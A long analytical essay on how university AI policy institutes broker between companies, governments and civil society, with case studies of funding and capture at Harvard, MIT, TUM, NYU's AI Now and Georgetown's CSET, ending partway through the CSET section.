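# University policy institutes as brokers between AI companies, governments and civil society

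## What a broker does, and how to tell independence from capture

University policy institutes are research centres that belong to a university, or grew out of one, and study public questions so that governments can act on the findings. The best known in artificial intelligence (AI) are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) at Stanford University, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a research group at Oxford. Their staff write reports, brief legislators, train officials and sometimes take temporary posts in government. Philanthropists fund much of this work, and AI companies fund part of it at some institutes.

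University policy institutes sit between the companies that build AI, the governments that regulate it, and the civil society groups (consumer bodies, civil rights organisations, trade unions, campaigners) that speak for the public. An institute in this position is usually called a broker, meaning a person or body that links groups with little direct contact or trust and can shape what passes between them. People disagree about how far these institutes have shaped what governments treat as the AI problem, and whether they did so independently or on behalf of their funders.

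### Why each side needs a go-between

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, write that AI companies know far more about their systems than any government does and can choose what information to release. One expert they interviewed gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models, at a time when other developers still customarily released such data.

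Officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. Officials therefore have good reason to discount what a company says, even when it is true. A university researcher who has examined the same evidence and agrees with the company helps it more than another page of its own briefing would.

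Governments are short of staff. Few specialist government bodies for AI existed when Stix (2021) wrote *Foundations for the Future*, about how to build public institutions for AI. Several countries have since founded such bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. But funding for staff is still a weak point. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no funding or depend on a third party to pay for them. This creates an opportunity for secondment, in which someone works in government temporarily while still employed by a university or think tank.

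Civil society has little access to policymakers. In 2023, 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI worked for industry, and industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. Wei and colleagues report both figures, which come from groups that campaign against corporate influence. The figures measure access rather than influence, but a group that rarely meets policymakers has an obvious use for a broker who does.

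A broker connects groups that otherwise have no contact. Suppose ten people work on AI in a company, ten in a ministry and ten in campaign groups, and each person knows everyone in their own group but nobody in the others. That leaves 300 pairs of people, 100 for each pairing of groups, with no way to reach each other. A professor who knows one person in each group connects all 300 pairs, and every message between groups passes through her. Sociologists call the gap between such groups a structural hole, and they measure a broker's position by counting how many of the shortest paths between other people run through the broker.

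If the professor's contact in the company gets to know her contact in the ministry directly, the hundred company-ministry pairs have a shorter route that bypasses her. She is then on only 200 paths, all of them to or from the campaigners, who still depend on her completely. So a broker's power comes from the ties that other people lack, and it shrinks as companies open government-affairs offices. It is greatest over the side with the fewest connections of its own, which in AI policy is usually civil society.

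A broker can also have an effect without an agenda. Stix makes this point about a body that only coordinates the work of others. When it looks for a common approach, it leaves out some efforts, and the efforts that started with the most resources have the best chance of setting that approach.

### Epistemic communities

A broker's position explains why officials take the professor's call, but not why they believe her. The standard account of why they believe her comes from international relations. In *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked how governments that did not understand a technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, came to agree on a response. His answer was the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to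 policy-relevant knowledge.

The members share four things. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act. They hold the same beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results. They judge whether knowledge is valid by the same criteria, which the group itself sets. And they have a common policy enterprise, in which they apply their professional skills to the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

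Suppose a group of researchers wants above all to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They believe that the danger rises with the computing power used in training, accept the same laboratory tests as evidence of danger, and want governments to license the largest training runs. This group would be an epistemic community. Without shared values, it would be a profession, like economists, who share methods but disagree about what policy is for. A group that shared values but not causal beliefs would be an interest group or a social movement.

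Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This difference matters for judging independence. Cross (2013) argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, because officials stop deferring to it once they suspect another motive.

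Such groups don't always have influence, and Haas's main condition for it is uncertainty. Leaders turn to outside experts when they lack adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge to predict what each option would do, and it often takes a crisis or a shock to make them notice the gap. They may not know where their own interests lie, and experts can tell them. The other condition is access, which experts gain through their training, prestige and reputation. Their influence lasts if they take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. Cross adds a third condition, cohesion, hypothesizing that a more internally united community will achieve more.

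Admirers of the concept tend to overlook two limits. Haas was explaining political influence, and he says outright that an epistemic community need not be right. Officials may also want experts for their own reasons. A minister who has already chosen a policy can ask for advice that will justify it, and can blame the advisers if the policy fails. Haas thinks experts brought in on those terms sometimes impose their own views anyway, but he doesn't claim they usually do.

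Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the idea to AI. Belfield worked at a university institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was writing about colleagues. He defined the AI community broadly, to include researchers, engineers, graduate students, non-profit staff and campaigners, and reviewed what they had done since 2013. In 2015, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter on autonomous weapons, and over 8,000 people signed another calling for safe and beneficial AI. In 2018, Google announced that it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after 3,000 employees objected to it. The European Commission also drew on a group of 52 experts for its ethics guidelines, and the commissioner in charge strongly indicated that regulation would follow from their work.

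Belfield explained this record with five factors that he took from Cross:

- the issue was uncertain and in the public eye;
- the community could reach decision makers and understood them;
- the problem was technical, and respected numbers existed for parts of it;
- the activists moved early, while others were still settling the terms of debate;
- they were credible, and more united than their opponents.

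He thought all five held in 2020 but expected some to weaken as the novelty wore off, the terms of debate became more fixed, and the issue became more partisan. Opportunities for influence might then shrink, though he doubted they would disappear.

There is stronger evidence that the AI community influenced the agenda than that it changed policy. Autonomous weapons reached the United Nations' agenda, but as Belfield acknowledges, no ban followed. The community he describes also fits Haas's definition loosely, because people who disagree about whether to do military work don't obviously share a policy enterprise. AI may instead contain several epistemic communities competing to influence the same officials. Belfield's other explanation, drawn from labour economics, doesn't apply to policy institutes. AI researchers could influence Google because the company could not easily replace them. A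 think tank's staff have no such bargaining power over a ministry, so they depend on their credibility.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The theory of epistemic communities describes how experts gain influence. In 2007 the American political scientist Roger Pielke sorted experts into four roles according to what they do with that influence. The pure scientist publishes research and stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions without telling them what to prefer. The issue advocate, according to naturalsciences.ch's summary, wants to reduce the choices on the table, often to a single one. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Pielke's definition of the honest broker's role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", after which decision makers narrow the options by their own values.

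AI policy has clear cases of both issue advocacy and honest brokering. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched in 2013 and recruited many AI researchers, is an issue advocate because it openly seeks an international ban on autonomous weapons. Stix's paper is close to honest brokering. It describes the jobs a possible European AI agency could do (coordinating, analysing, developing, investigating), gives benefits and drawbacks, and declines to say which set-up is best. Even so, it widens the choice only within its starting view that governments will probably need new institutions, so it gives much less help to a reader who doubts that Europe needs an agency.

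The label "honest broker" needs some care. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies it to civil society groups that comment on US rules because of the range of sources they cite, but does not record which options the groups favour.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but worries about stealth advocacy, in which an expert claims only to report the science while using that authority to push a preferred policy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he also doubts that any one person can easily be an arbiter or an honest broker in a heated debate, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. This is a reason to use institutes as brokers, provided they hire people who disagree with one another.

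Critics think the ideal of the honest broker is confused. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), follows the political scientist Charles Lindblom in holding that all analysis serves some constituency. On this view, the most anyone can ask for is a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to having a side and still tries to help others solve the problem. If that is right, an institute that declares itself neutral should worry readers more than one that names its commitments. The two ideals differ less in practice than they seem to, though, because under either one readers want to know whose views an institute leaves out and who funds it.

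### Capture

Critics who think an institute has sold out tend to say that industry has captured it, but they use the word loosely. Yackee (2014), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, finds that scholars also lack a clear definition of agency capture and a common way to identify it. Three meanings are worth distinguishing.

Regulatory capture happens when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. The definition in Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's book, quoted in the review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, adds that this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". For Wei and colleagues, capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through an identifiable mechanism. The outcome can be a rule that is too weak, or one so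 strict that only existing firms can afford to comply. Capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in arguing against a central AI regulator. The same paper warns that AI threatens the economic interests of many other established groups, including higher education, so universities have interests of their own at stake.

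Academic capture is industry influence, through money, data, computing power or jobs, over which research people do, publish or hear about. A university laboratory that cannot afford to train large models has to use a company's computers, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought this favoured research useful to the company. Wei and colleagues treat academics and think tanks as intermediaries. Influence over a professor becomes regulatory capture only if the professor then shifts policy against the public interest, so an institute could depend entirely on its donors and still have no effect on the law.

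Agenda capture is control by funders or companies over which problems and remedies get discussed. It can happen without anyone saying anything false. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Unlike regulatory capture, agenda capture can come from a charitable foundation that no regulator oversees, so the term is especially relevant to university institutes.

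Each charge is hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that several generations of research have mostly found partial associations and correlations. Tran and colleagues paraphrase his warning that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. If an AI company asks for mandatory safety tests and the government then requires them, the company may have pushed the rule through. It may also have expected the rule and asked for it to look responsible, or the company and the government may both have reacted to the same accident. Or the tests may simply be a good idea. The rule matches the request in every case, so telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the officials would have done otherwise and what the public interest required. Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews produced 14 different goals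 for AI regulation, which suggests that the public interest is itself hard to define.

### Paying people who already agree

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people whose sincere commitments already match their own, "rather than paying them to change their view". Philanthropists can produce the same selection effect.

The philanthropy that matters most here has close links with effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford around 2010 whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Many of them rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the world's most urgent problems. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, developed in close contact with the movement and is a large funder of AI policy work.

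The following numbers are an illustration, and describe no real field. Of 100 scholars, 40 hold view A and 60 hold view B. Each writes one paper a year, so A has 40% of the papers. A donor who favours A gives 20 of the A-holders enough money and time to write three papers each. Those 20 now produce 60 papers, the other 20 A-holders produce 20, and the B-holders produce 60 as before. A's share is

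(60 + 20) / (60 + 20 + 60) = 80 / 140 ≈ 57%.

Nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe, and a poll of the hundred would still come out 60 to 40 for B. But an official who relies on the literature will conclude that the field leans towards A. Just ten grants on the same terms would have been enough to bring the two views level, at 60 papers each.

The donor could fairly reply that the original 40% was not a neutral baseline, since somebody paid for those scholars' jobs too, and earlier funders may have neglected A for bad reasons. The arithmetic doesn't determine which view deserved more papers, but it does show that every scholar would honestly answer no if asked whether the money changed their conclusions, so the question would not reveal the effect.

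### Four tests

Independence and influence are separate properties, and an institute can have either without the other. Four tests get at them from the outside.

An institute's independence depends partly on who funds it and on what terms. An endowment that a donor can't take back leaves more freedom than a project grant that comes up for renewal every two years. It also matters whether one funder supplies most of the budget, picks the topic or sees drafts. Support can also come as computing time or access to unreleased models. Disclosure is often incomplete, even among people who study capture. Wei and colleagues, whose lead author held a fellowship at the RAND think tank, credit "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming the supporters.

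One way to assess a broker's independence is to check who moves between which employers. People who move into government bring knowledge that governments say they need, but they also bring loyalties and friendships. Haas saw official posts as the way an expert group makes its influence last, so a secondment programme is evidence of influence, whatever its motives. It is weaker evidence about independence. In the ozone dispute, atmospheric scientists employed by a company stuck to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. An employer's name on a CV is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not proof of capture.

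One test of independence is whether the institute has published against its funders' interests. This is the closest test to Haas's point about experts who withdraw when the evidence turns against them. A report that cost a funder money or embarrassed it is strong evidence, particularly if the grant was up for renewal. Silence is weaker evidence than people suppose, because scholars whom a donor chose for their agreement may sincerely find nothing to criticize.

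Haas sets out a method, which he calls straightforward but painstaking, for judging whether policy would have been different without the institute. The researcher identifies the members and their beliefs, traces what they did and whom they persuaded, works out which credible alternatives their influence ruled out, and then looks for other explanations of what the officials did. It helps to compare countries where the group was active with countries where it was not, and the years before its arrival with the years after. Most claims about the influence of AI institutes rest on weaker evidence, such as a citation in a government document or a former employee in a relevant government office. This evidence is useful, but a citation doesn't show whether a minister learned something from a report or had already decided and wanted support for the decision.

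## AI ethics programmes at Harvard, MIT, New York University and Munich, 2017 to 2023

Few AI researchers studied the ethics of their field before 2016. By 2019 the subject had its own conferences and institutes, and much of their funding came from technology companies or from people who had grown rich from them. These programmes are easier to judge than most, because a graduate student who worked in one of them published some of its internal emails, and because one centre that began with company money became one of the companies' harshest critics.

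### The Harvard and MIT fund

In January 2017 a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. They aimed to apply the humanities and social sciences to the development of AI, according to Omidyar Network's press release, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The anchor institutions were the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

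GeekWire reported that Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board, gave $10 million to the $27 million fund. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, gave the same amount. The Knight Foundation, whose money comes from newspapers, gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million each. Counting the Hewlett Foundation, whose money goes back to Hewlett-Packard, technology fortunes supplied $21 million, or 78% of the total. No technology company was a donor, though, so the fund had only an indirect link to the firms its grantees were studying.

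The first grants, worth $7.6 million, went to nine organisations. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* gave their purpose as amplifying the voice of civil society. But the MIT Media Lab reported that $5.9 million went to the anchor institutions, two university centres that were already well connected. That left about $1.7 million for the other recipients. The work covered the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and the Media Lab's researchers soon came into conflict with an industry group over the criminal justice work.

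### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years in direct funding for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Quiñonero Candela (2019), Facebook's director of applied machine learning, announced the gift in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, so it was the donor who called the institute "independent" in that title. TUM's own notice, *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the sum as 6.5 million euros and reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, had confirmed it to the university's vice-president at a conference in Munich.

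Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who was to lead the institute, described the terms in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). Written statements allowed the institute to spend the money "on any kind of research that we would like". No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board, and the institute was looking for other backers. The money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rather than new permanent chairs. Lütge argued that the institute would therefore feel less pressure to win a second grant and could risk antagonising Facebook.

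That last argument can easily support the opposite conclusion. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends with the grant has more reason to avoid annoying the donor than a professor whose post is permanent, because the researcher may need another grant to stay employed. Facebook had called this grant "initial", suggesting that more money might follow.

In July 2019 the Bavarian government told the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, that donors could have no influence on the content of research and that Facebook had set no conditions. It relied on the university for the second claim. In the same answer it admitted that the science ministry did not have the text of the contract, so the government could not check the terms itself.

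Public money for AI was also available. The federal government told the Bundestag that its 2019 budget provided 500 million euros to strengthen its AI strategy in that and later years, and that it already funded the Weizenbaum-Institut in Berlin, which worked on such questions. Facebook's gift was equal to 1.3% of the 500 million euros. According to TUM, the gift would speed up a strategy that went back to 2012, when the university founded a centre for technology and society. By that account, Facebook sped up something the university already wanted to do. This is a fair defence of the gift, but it is also an example of the selection effect.

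Virginia Dignum, a researcher at Delft who had worked with Lütge, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to avoid regulation by claiming to act ethically. She said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Lütge conceded that companies sometimes fund academic guidance for this purpose, but argued that Facebook had said it was happy to accept government oversight. He also saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer or safer for many people.

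Lütge's guarantees protect against academic capture, because they stop Facebook from dictating a result. Dignum had a different worry, closer to agenda capture. If the mere existence of an ethics institute helps the company, the company benefits whatever the institute publishes, and no contract clause about academic freedom changes that.

### Ochigame's case against "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director. Ochigame stopped in August 2019, when Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. That December, Ochigame argued in The Intercept article *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that the new academic interest in AI ethics had served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid binding restrictions on controversial technology.

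Ochigame's argument starts with three ways a government can handle a technology such as facial recognition. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles. It can require technical adjustments that barely reduce profits, such as tests for racial bias. Or it can severely restrict or ban the technology, as San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville did in 2019. Companies tend to accept voluntary principles and mild rules, and to oppose bans. Microsoft, for example, lobbied in Washington State for a law requiring bias tests. Large firms may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford the staff to comply with it and smaller rivals can't. Ochigame argued that research on "fair" algorithms suits this preference because it treats the harm as a defect that engineers can repair.

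The evidence from inside MIT concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and charities could also join, and MIT's Media Lab was a member. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California law that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. These scores are statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to miss trial or commit a crime if released. The Media Lab group had concluded that courts shouldn't use them to decide whom to jail, because data on arrests and convictions are a poor guide to how individuals behave. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly.

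Ochigame and three colleagues objected and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed with much of the criticism. He told David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that "they water down stuff we try to say". But Ito also described Siegel as a potential funder, and the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. In January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said they had started with better intentions.

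This case is unusually good evidence of how a broker can fail the people it speaks for. A university's researchers reached a view, an industry body weakened it, and the university remained a member. The pressure didn't come from the donors to the Harvard and MIT fund, whose money paid for the group that did the research opposing risk scores. Ochigame thought that money left Ito free to quit. Omidyar, one of the two largest donors, also funded The Intercept, which published the attack. Ito's wish to stay on good terms with executives and investors seems to have done more harm than any grant condition.

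The other evidence is weaker. Ochigame set the companies' ethical principles beside the scandals of 2018, such as the leak of data on more than 50 million Facebook users to a firm working for Donald Trump's campaign. But Microsoft published its principles in January 2018, two months before the first of those scandals, so the dates don't show that it was reacting to them, though it may have seen trouble coming. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of an influential 2012 paper on fairness in algorithms, told Ochigame that Microsoft's managers had encouraged her to pursue the subject because an advertising system "free of regulatory problems" would be good business. She had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and Ochigame believed her intentions were honest, so Microsoft seems to have backed a sincere researcher whose interests already suited the company.

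The article contains no rebuttal from Ito or Suleyman, who didn't respond to requests for comment, or from Microsoft, which declined to comment. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, offered a more general reply in 2020. She argued that companies that use ethics as decoration and critics who dismiss it as decoration both misunderstand the purpose of moral philosophy, which can lead to the conclusion that a technology should be banned.

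In the bail case, the Partnership noted in its final statement that many experts thought courts should never detain people on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession, which was easy to make because none of the big member companies sold such tools to courts. That may be true, but companies with no product at stake also had less reason to weaken the statement. The explanation fits concessions and refusals equally well, so the episode does little to confirm it. The episode did not end in a policy either, because California's voters rejected the law in a referendum in November 2020.

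Ochigame also claimed that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the technology lobby's agenda, but gave no count, and someone in one laboratory can't see the balance of a whole field. Even a count wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's conclusions, because companies can fund scientists whose views already suit them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" and add that the favoured scientists win promotion, which raises the standing of their views. These scientists needn't win the argument, since it may be enough to convince regulators that the matter is still in dispute. All of this could have happened in AI ethics even if every paper was honest.

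It's also unclear what the law would have looked like without the ethics programmes. Four cities banned facial recognition while the programmes were active. In Europe, the Commission's 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines in 2019, and the binding AI Act followed in 2024. So talk of ethics did not prevent binding law. Ochigame's claim is more plausible as a claim about the kind of law that followed, since the AI Act bans a few uses outright and otherwise relies largely on documentation, testing and oversight, which companies can accept.

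The field did not silence its critics. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue*, an academic collection. The Harvard and MIT fund had helped to create the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, with Google, Facebook and Microsoft as fellow sponsors. In 2026 the conference accepted *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, which describes the capture of AI regulation as an emergency and criticises technology companies' sponsorship of the conference. A company that sponsors a venue evidently doesn't control everything that appears there, but sponsorship may still improve its image, which is what Birhane and colleagues object to.

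### AI Now breaks with the companies

Ochigame's list of compromised centres included the AI Now Institute at New York University (NYU). Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, launched it in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Both founders were studying their own employers. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of the institute's early costs, so its funding looked much like that of the Munich institute.

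AI Now, at New York University, developed very differently. In November 2018 Whittaker helped to organise a walkout of thousands of Google employees over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She left Google in 2019, after accusing it of retaliating against her and pressing her to give up her work at AI Now. That December the institute called for a ban on making important decisions about people's lives with software that supposedly reads emotions. It later gave up corporate donations. AI Now therefore chose to become independent of the companies after it was founded, and its founders' break with their employers probably mattered more than the wording of any donations policy.

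In "The Steep Cost of Capture", an essay published in late 2021, Whittaker explained why she thought such a policy was insufficient. She compared the technology companies' hold on AI research with the American military's dominance of science during the Cold War. University researchers depend on the companies for data, computing power and the programming tools they use every day. In a line that Birhane and colleagues quote, Whittaker wrote that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims". She also pointed to professors who draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, and to doctoral programmes and joint grants that companies help to fund.

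If she is right, refusing a company's money removes only the most visible tie. AI Now could refuse it because its social research and policy analysis needed little computing power. A laboratory that wants to test the largest models needs access to them, and may have to get it from the companies. A policy institute can therefore follow AI Now's example much more easily than a computer science department can. But an institute that keeps away from the companies will know less about what they are building.

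### Critics inside the regulator

In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed Whittaker as a senior adviser on AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, joined the agency as advisers. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, so it had power over Whittaker's former employer and several companies that AI Now criticised.

In form, this resembles the movement of staff between other institutes and government, such as the secondments from Georgetown. Haas also expected expert groups to take this route. If a former Google lobbyist in a ministry is a warning sign, a campaigner against Google in the agency that regulates it deserves scrutiny too. Amazon and Facebook had already raised that objection to Khan herself, asking her to stay out of cases about them because she had criticised them in print.

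There are two differences. Whittaker, Kak and West had no financial interest in pleasing the companies they would help to regulate, so "regulatory capture" is the wrong term for their appointment. They were also open about what they wanted, and their work made clear that they were issue advocates, in Pielke's terms, rather than honest brokers.

Their brokerage was also limited to one side. They could bring the concerns of technology workers and civil rights groups to an agency where those groups had fewer contacts than industry did, but they could do little to carry messages between the agency and the companies, which had little reason to trust them.

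There is little evidence that the AI Now advisers changed FTC policy. Khan had made her name in 2017 with an article attacking Amazon's market power, and she chose advisers who agreed with her. The FTC's toughest AI remedy came in January 2021, ten months before their appointments, when the agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, agree to delete the algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In August 2022, while they were advising the FTC, it asked for public comments on possible rules about commercial surveillance, but no final rule followed under Khan. The advisers may well have improved the agency's questions, but it is hard to point to a decision that would have been different without them.

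Whittaker left in 2022 to run the messaging service Signal. Kak and West returned to lead AI Now, which became independent of NYU. In 2025 it was among the groups behind the People's AI Action Plan. Birhane and colleagues describe the plan as a coalition's counterweight to a White House plan that the coalition accused technology companies of writing. In about eight years, AI Now had gone from a university unit with company funding to advising a regulator, and then to campaigning from outside.

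### Joan Donovan and Harvard

In December 2023 Joan Donovan, a sociologist who studies online misinformation, made public a complaint alleging that Harvard had closed her project to protect donors with ties to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the events coincided with a $500 million donation from the foundation of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

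Donovan had joined Harvard's Kennedy School in 2018 as a staff member, not faculty, to run its Technology and Social Change project. Her lawyers set out her account in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023). She raised $12 million in grants and gifts, including $700,000 from the Miami Foundation, which also handled the Harvard and MIT fund's money. She declined Facebook's offers of support. In autumn 2021 she obtained the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed, and began working with colleagues to publish them in an archive.

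The documents mattered because outsiders rarely see what the companies know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how a company's standards of evidence can affect which findings count. A study that Meta ran with academics on the 2020 election found that leaving the platform cut votes for Trump by 2.6%. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there were no effect) was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the result no longer counted as significant. Meta's own research on the platform's benefits to well-being had accepted anything below 0.1, a standard the corrected election result would have met. The correction was good practice, but Meta should not have used a looser standard for findings in its favour.

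Donovan's case rests mainly on a sequence of events. On 29 October 2021 she spoke about the leaked files to the Dean's Council, a group of the school's financial supporters. The audience included Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications and policy. Ten days later the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, wrote to her with pointed questions about her research. On 7 December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative pledged the $500 million for a university-wide AI centre. In August 2022, four days after attending Sandberg's wedding, Elmendorf told Donovan that the project would have to end. He had been Sandberg's undergraduate adviser, and she gave the school more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018, according to Semafor's *Inside Harvard’s misinformation meltdown* (2023).

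Harvard denied all of Donovan's allegations. *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023) reports that the school's spokesman called the claims of donor interference false. School policy required a faculty member to lead every research project. The school looked for one without success, then gave the project more than a year to wind down. Harvard said it had not fired Donovan, and most of her team stayed on in new roles. None of the $500 million went to the Kennedy School. Latanya Sweeney, the professor who led the archive of leaked files, said that "Meta exerted no influence over FBarchive or any of our/my work". The archive did open to the public, which weakens the theory that Harvard wanted to bury it.

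Stephanie Lee's investigation in the Chronicle of Higher Education, published in June 2024, is the best independent check on Donovan's account. Hot Air (2024), a conservative blog hostile to Donovan, reprints long passages of it. Donovan had said that Schrage monopolised the discussion so angrily that someone had to calm him down. In the recording that Harvard showed Lee, Schrage speaks for three minutes without mentioning the leaked files, and Donovan answers for five and a half minutes without interruption. Eleven former members of Donovan's project told the Chronicle that they had seen no evidence that Meta had pressured Harvard to end it.

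A narrower version of Donovan's claim holds up better. It seems likely that objections from the school's donors reached Elmendorf and shaped the questions he emailed her. According to the recording, Schrage asked her at the meeting how she defined misinformation. Two people who were present told Semafor that he also put forward Facebook's view that a platform shouldn't be the arbiter of truth. In his email, Elmendorf asked how she defined misinformation and what to do when there is "no independent arbiter of truth". He added that "someone pointed out to me" how little the school's misinformation journal had published about Facebook. These are obvious questions for an economist like Elmendorf to ask, but he opened the email by referring to the meeting. Few of Facebook's critics would have had that kind of access.

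The faculty rule explains why Elmendorf could end the project, but not why he did so when he did. Donovan said that Harvard routinely made exceptions to the rule, and Semafor reported that the dean could grant one himself. A faculty member had formally sponsored the project since 2019, though a Harvard official said she was "not really leading that project intellectually". Harvard officials said that Donovan's prominence had nothing to do with the decision, but in January 2023 Elmendorf wrote to her about "my earlier decision about not raising the profile of your projects". Semafor described a cautious school in a hostile political climate, where a separate paper in the misinformation journal had already led to a retraction and a defamation suit. Fear of controversy explains the closure at least as well as the gift does, even if Meta asked for nothing.

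The terms of Donovan's funding gave her little protection. One grant agreement named her as a key person and let the funder stop paying if she left without an acceptable replacement. But a $5 million gift, the largest she described, left all decisions about research to the school. Elmendorf told Montgomery that academic freedom gives faculty the choice of projects and of when to publish, and Donovan wasn't on the faculty. Even if she raised all her money outside the technology industry, a dean could still close the project. By her account, about $3.1 million of the $5 million gift was left when the project closed, and Elmendorf refused to consider returning it.

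## Georgetown's CSET and the controls on chip exports to China, 2019 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US government stopped American companies from selling China the most capable AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Almost three years before the controls, CSET, then less than a year old, had published a short paper on why chips were China's weak point in AI. By the time of the rule, several people from CSET had worked on technology policy in the White House. Critics have since argued that all this served the investments of the billionaire who funded CSET.

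### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown to launch the centre, a large sum compared with its other individual grants. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that government decisions about AI could do great good or great harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee, so officials would need good advice. Jason Matheny, the centre's first director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy had checked his reputation with people in defence and intelligence. The centre's stated goals included preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". The movement of CSET people into government, which critics later presented as a discovery, had therefore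 been a public aim from the start.

One of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding CSET was that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, a criticism it took from Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. It feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make accidents and arms races more likely. Yet CSET became best known for showing the United States how to keep a lead over China. The two positions can be compatible, since someone who fears a race might still want one side far enough ahead to act cautiously. But if Open Philanthropy had been dictating CSET's results, it would probably have asked for something closer to its stated worry.

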